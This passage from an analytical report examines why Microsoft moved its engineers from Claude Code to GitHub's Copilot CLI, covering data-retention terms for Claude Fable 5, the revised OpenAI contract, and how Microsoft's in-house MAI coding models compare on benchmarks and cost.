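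The later orders also came from different people. Jha wrote the May memo for Experiences + Devices, while the October report names Guthrie and Parikh, and its only specific cap is for Cloud and AI. Parikh's division includes GitHub, which connects him to both periods. He had a reason to want more Copilot users in May and lower costs per user in October.

The old $100,000 limit makes it harder to argue that cost drove the May decision. Unless Microsoft had a stricter rule in the spring and then relaxed it, more than 60,000 people in Cloud and AI could each spend at least that much a month while another division was losing Claude Code. A company in a hurry to save money would probably have lowered the limit first, since almost nobody would have noticed. The limit may have been a leftover that no one had thought about, but that would mean no one was watching the bill very closely.

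## Contracts and in-house models as evidence of less reliance on outside providers

An engineer using Claude Code relies on Anthropic for both the harness and the model, and Anthropic sets the terms for using the model, such as how long it keeps the engineer's prompts. The move to Copilot CLI immediately replaced only the harness.

| Layer | In Claude Code | In Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anthropic's | GitHub's |
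| Model | Claude | Claude, until the engineer or an administrator chooses another |
| Supplier's terms | Anthropic's | Still Anthropic's whenever the model is Claude |

The switch by itself is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft wanted to depend less on Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger if Microsoft was also building substitutes for Claude and using them in place of outside models. By late 2026 it was doing both, but mostly for routine work, and it was still selling Claude to its customers.

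### Claude Fable 5 and its data retention rule

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, three weeks before the deadline. According to Kanchwala, Anthropic called it the most powerful model it had made widely available. As a new condition of using the model, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that its safety classifiers can look for harmful or abusive use, and then deletes them. GitHub (2026) warned customers about this rule when it added the model to Copilot, and left the model off for businesses until an administrator turned it on.

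Warren reported the next day, in The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, that Claude Fable 5 was missing from the internal versions of GitHub Copilot used by Microsoft's own engineers. The other Claude models were still available because they ran under zero data retention, which means the supplier doesn't store the prompts. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* said the worry was that employees might share confidential information with the model. Microsoft's legal and compliance teams were reviewing how Anthropic would handle the data.

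Suppose the login team asks its agent to look for a security hole in Microsoft's unreleased sign-in code. The harness, either Claude Code or Copilot CLI, sends the relevant files with the request. If the model is Fable 5, Anthropic may keep a copy of that code for a month, whichever harness sent it. Engineers who had already moved to Copilot CLI faced the same restriction they would have faced in Claude Code.

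Owning the harness made the restriction easy to carry out, since Microsoft only had to leave one model off a list. Microsoft sold Fable 5 to customers but kept it from its own staff because each customer could decide whether to accept the retention rule, and Microsoft, as a user of its own product, had decided not to for the time being.

Three days after the launch, the US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone until July 1. Microsoft had told its engineers about the switch by mid-May, so the withdrawal can't explain the decision. But it does show an advantage of a harness with models from several companies, since a Copilot CLI user who loses one supplier's model can switch to another's. It's unclear whether Microsoft let its staff use Fable 5 after it became available again.

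### What the OpenAI agreements changed

Microsoft has depended on OpenAI longer than on any other outside AI provider, and their contract affects what Microsoft may build for itself. Microsoft had already been free to train top models for six months when the two companies amended the contract in April 2026, two and a half weeks before Warren's newsletter.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it could "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The word "now" implies that earlier terms had held Microsoft back. Microsoft still had to stay under certain computing-power thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, but these were far above what anyone was using to train leading models at the time.

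As Microsoft (2026) described it, the April amendment was mainly about sales and money. OpenAI could offer all its products on any company's cloud. Microsoft kept a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, where its license had previously been exclusive, and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. The announcement includes nothing about Microsoft training its own models. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. Part of the amendment therefore officially permitted something already under way.

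Microsoft's rights under the October terms cover the weights of OpenAI's models, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights and a license to use them, a company can run a model on its own computers and is less exposed if the developer later changes its conditions. No public document gives Microsoft a similar right to Claude. As far as outsiders can tell, Microsoft buys access to Claude, and Anthropic can attach a new rule to its next model, as it did with Fable 5.

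A Microsoft engineer who switches from Claude to GPT is still using an outside company's model, but Microsoft's terms for GPT are much more secure until 2032. The end of the revenue share is also consistent with The Information's report that Microsoft can use OpenAI's models for free, although the announcement doesn't include a price for the license.

### MAI-Code-1-Flash

Microsoft also trains its own models, called MAI, at its in-house laboratory, Microsoft AI. It presented MAI-Code-1-Flash, the coding model The Information described in late May, at Build on June 2.

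Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) lists training dates of March to May 2026. Microsoft therefore began training the model before the April amendment, and executives who discussed Claude Code in early May could have known that a Microsoft coding model was weeks from release.

The order in which MAI-Code-1-Flash was released doesn't suggest that Microsoft planned the switch around it. GitHub (2026) first offered the model in VS Code, to people with individual subscriptions. It reached Copilot CLI, the tool Claude Code users were moving to, on June 18 (GitHub, *MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces*, 2026). Companies could turn it on from June 26, four days before the deadline (GitHub, *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, 2026). Microsoft may have given its own engineers earlier access, but if it had needed this model to replace Claude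 on the command line, it would probably have released it there first.

It is also a small model. Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) put its size at 5 billion parameters, while the model card lists 137 billion. Both figures are probably right, because the model is a mixture of experts, which contains many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026), for the version released in August, lists 138 billion parameters in total and 5 billion active at a time. The active count largely determines how much computing each token takes, so such a model can be cheap to run.

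Microsoft AI compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, on four sets of programming tasks. The token figures are averages per task, in thousands.

| Test | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Haiku 4.5 | Tokens, MAI | Tokens, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 10.8 | 27.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 15.3 | 17.2 |
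| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 21.6 | 25.0 |

The 16-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is large for two small models. But the saving advertised in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), "up to 60% fewer tokens", comes only from SWE-Bench Verified, whose answers some models had memorized. On the other three sets, the saving was between 6% and 14%. The announcement also reports that MAI-Code-1-Flash beats Haiku at visual coding, but the model card shows Haiku slightly ahead, 36.6 to 36.4.

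MAI-Code-1-Flash and Haiku both ran in GitHub's harness, but only MAI-Code-1-Flash had trained in it. Microsoft had also trained MAI-Code-1-Flash on variants of SWE-Bench tasks, which is normal practice but makes a good score on three SWE-Bench sets less surprising. The bigger problem is the choice of Haiku, which isn't the model that makes people like Claude Code. An engineer giving up Claude Opus would want to know how MAI-Code-1-Flash compares with Opus, and Microsoft published no such comparison.

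For the login team, the new model could possibly replace Haiku on small jobs, such as renaming a function everywhere or writing a routine test. It was no reason to stop using Opus on a bug that two colleagues had failed to fix.

### MAI-Thinking-1

At the same conference, Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a much larger model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. Microsoft trained MAI-Code-1-Flash from an unfinished version of this model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) calls MAI-Thinking-1 "toe-to-toe with Claude Opus 4.6" on SWE-Bench Pro. In a blind comparison on 1,276 varied tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

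That rival is more relevant, but the evidence is weaker. Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers' own documents, so the models may have run in different harnesses. The raters judged how helpful the answers were on a wide range of tasks, not whether code changes passed the tests in a large repository. Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) reported that Microsoft meant the model to compete more on cost than on matching the most powerful models.

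It also wasn't ready in time, since its public preview on Microsoft Foundry began in August, six weeks after the deadline. At the end of June, the small model was the only new Microsoft model available in the public version of Copilot CLI.

Microsoft says it built both models without distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Distillation can lead to a legal dispute over the other company's terms of use, which would partly defeat the purpose of relying less on outside providers.

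### Where MAI models replaced outside ones

In July, Microsoft began running some product features on its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 7. Microsoft moved only a small share of prompts. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* cited Bloomberg for a figure of tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook, out of the millions that Copilot handles. If that were 50,000 out of 5 million, the share would be 1%.

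Microsoft AI published its own account two weeks later, in *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*. It had trained MAI-Code-1-Flash further on spreadsheet work. Based on feedback from Excel users, the resulting model performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks", and it could run on older, cheaper chips. Microsoft AI listed Outlook among the products still to come, so the Outlook prompts Bloomberg counted may have been part of a trial.

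The model was one of many options in GitHub Copilot. Developers in VS Code accepted about 10% more of its code than of Haiku 4.5's or GPT-5.4 Mini's, and were 11% more likely to return to it on several days than to Haiku. It also used 10% fewer tokens in the median case, "with more user-initiated turns". Microsoft presents the extra turns as a good sign, but they might mean that people had to ask again because the first answer was inadequate. A model that gives short answers can appear efficient while leaving more of the work to the user.

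Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave a longer list of uses for the laboratory's models on July 29 in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026). He writes that they make images in PowerPoint and Bing, speak to callers in customer service software and transcribe doctors' visits, in many cases with chip costs 50% to 90% lower. Most of the outside models he names are OpenAI's. The only Claude models he mentions are Haiku, in the coding comparison, and Mythos, in a security test. If Microsoft is trying to become independent of outside providers, the effort is at least as much about OpenAI as about Anthropic.

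The coding model then improved quickly. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026), developers told Microsoft that command-line tasks and .NET, its own programming platform, mattered to them. The August version scored 22% better on a terminal test in Copilot CLI and 15% better on .NET tasks, at a quarter of the earlier price. This somewhat supports Jha's argument about shaping a product, because within ten weeks Microsoft had heard complaints through its harness and changed the model inside it, which it could not have done with Claude. Xu (2026), of the VS Code team, similarly argues in *MAI-Code-1-Flash* that training a model for one harness improves both quality and efficiency.

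Microsoft also used records of how engineers work with an agent when Microsoft AI tested MAI-Code-1-Flash partly on tasks adapted from real Copilot use. It isn't publicly known whether any of those tasks came from Microsoft's own staff, and the company already had plenty of examples from the millions of outside developers who use Copilot.

### The November models against the leading ones

Microsoft's current coding models are MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash, released on November 17. GitHub (2026) describes MAI Code 2 as suited to deep debugging and changes across many files, which is much closer to what people used Claude Code for. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.

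If Opus 5.5 solved 75 tasks out of 100, a model at 96% of its level would solve 72. An engineer might not notice the difference for weeks unless the three additional failures were on important tasks.

吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, gives Microsoft's figures for the average cost of a task as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft's figure for its own model uses a promotional price, half the full one. At full price the task would cost about $0.62, which is 81% of the cost with GPT-6.1 Sol and 10% of the cost with Opus. Most of the saving over OpenAI's model would disappear, but the saving over Opus would still be large. Microsoft puts the cost of MAI Code 2 Flash at 65% of GPT-6 Luna's, also at the promotional price. At full price Flash would cost 30% more than Luna, though it scored higher.

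These scores are averages over four benchmarks, which Microsoft ran in Copilot CLI. The models used for comparison are also slightly behind the best available. GitHub added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to Copilot the same day Microsoft compared its model with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable models rank above Opus. Microsoft says it hasn't yet tuned the new models for scientific research or very long agent tasks. So MAI Code 2 is near the leading models on everyday coding and probably well behind them on the long, difficult jobs that heavy users give to an agent.

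This changed the possible effects of the May decision on Microsoft's staff. In June, an engineer who switched from Claude to a Microsoft model was getting a clearly worse model. By late November, many engineers could have used a Microsoft model for most of their daily work, and the October instruction to favor models from companies other than Anthropic had become easier to follow.

However, not all Microsoft-branded models are built entirely in-house. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Decision-1.1, which Microsoft released the same day to make quick choices inside software, runs on Google's Gemma 4. Gemma is an open-weight model, so Microsoft can keep its own copy if Google suddenly withdraws it, but Google still did the original training.

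### Reasons to doubt a break with Anthropic

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic, which a company trying to leave a supplier doesn't usually do. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, 30 times Microsoft's projected yearly bill for its own employees' use of Anthropic's technology. Microsoft gains when Anthropic grows, and much of that growth would come from customers using Claude, so Microsoft has little reason to want Claude to fail. It can still want its own engineers to use Claude sparingly, even if it wants other companies to use it heavily.

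Microsoft also continued to sell Claude through Foundry and GitHub Copilot and kept it in its office software. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI models explained* (2026) described the MAI models as running "alongside, rather than in place of" the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Microsoft's Copilot products. IntuitionLabs is a consultancy summarizing public material, but GitHub's own releases are consistent with its description. GitHub added MAI Code 2 to Copilot's long list of models without removing any of Anthropic's.

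In his July essay, Suleyman gives the clearest statement of what Microsoft wants instead of a break with outside providers. He argues that every business must assume it could lose any model it depends on, through a security incident, a policy disagreement or a geopolitical shift, and should therefore build its harness so that it can replace any model inside. He wrote this four weeks after Fable 5 returned from its export control suspension, an example of such a loss.

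By this argument, Microsoft should standardize on Copilot CLI rather than Claude Code even if Claude is the best model, because Anthropic built Claude Code around its own models. Claude can stay available in Copilot CLI for as long as it is worth using. The argument explains the May decision rather well, but Suleyman, whose laboratory supplies the substitute models, made it in July and didn't mention Claude Code. There is no public evidence that Jha or anyone else made it in May.

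Microsoft could keep using outside models even if it is able to replace them. Suleyman's example is a security system in which a small Microsoft model handles up to 90% of the tasks and an OpenAI model handles the hardest 10%. If Microsoft's engineers split 100 coding tasks the same way between MAI Code 2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the 90 easier tasks would cost about $28 and the 10 hard ones $63, at the average costs Microsoft published in November. The total would be $91, which is 86% less than the $631 for Opus alone, and more than two-thirds of that $91 would still be spent on Claude.
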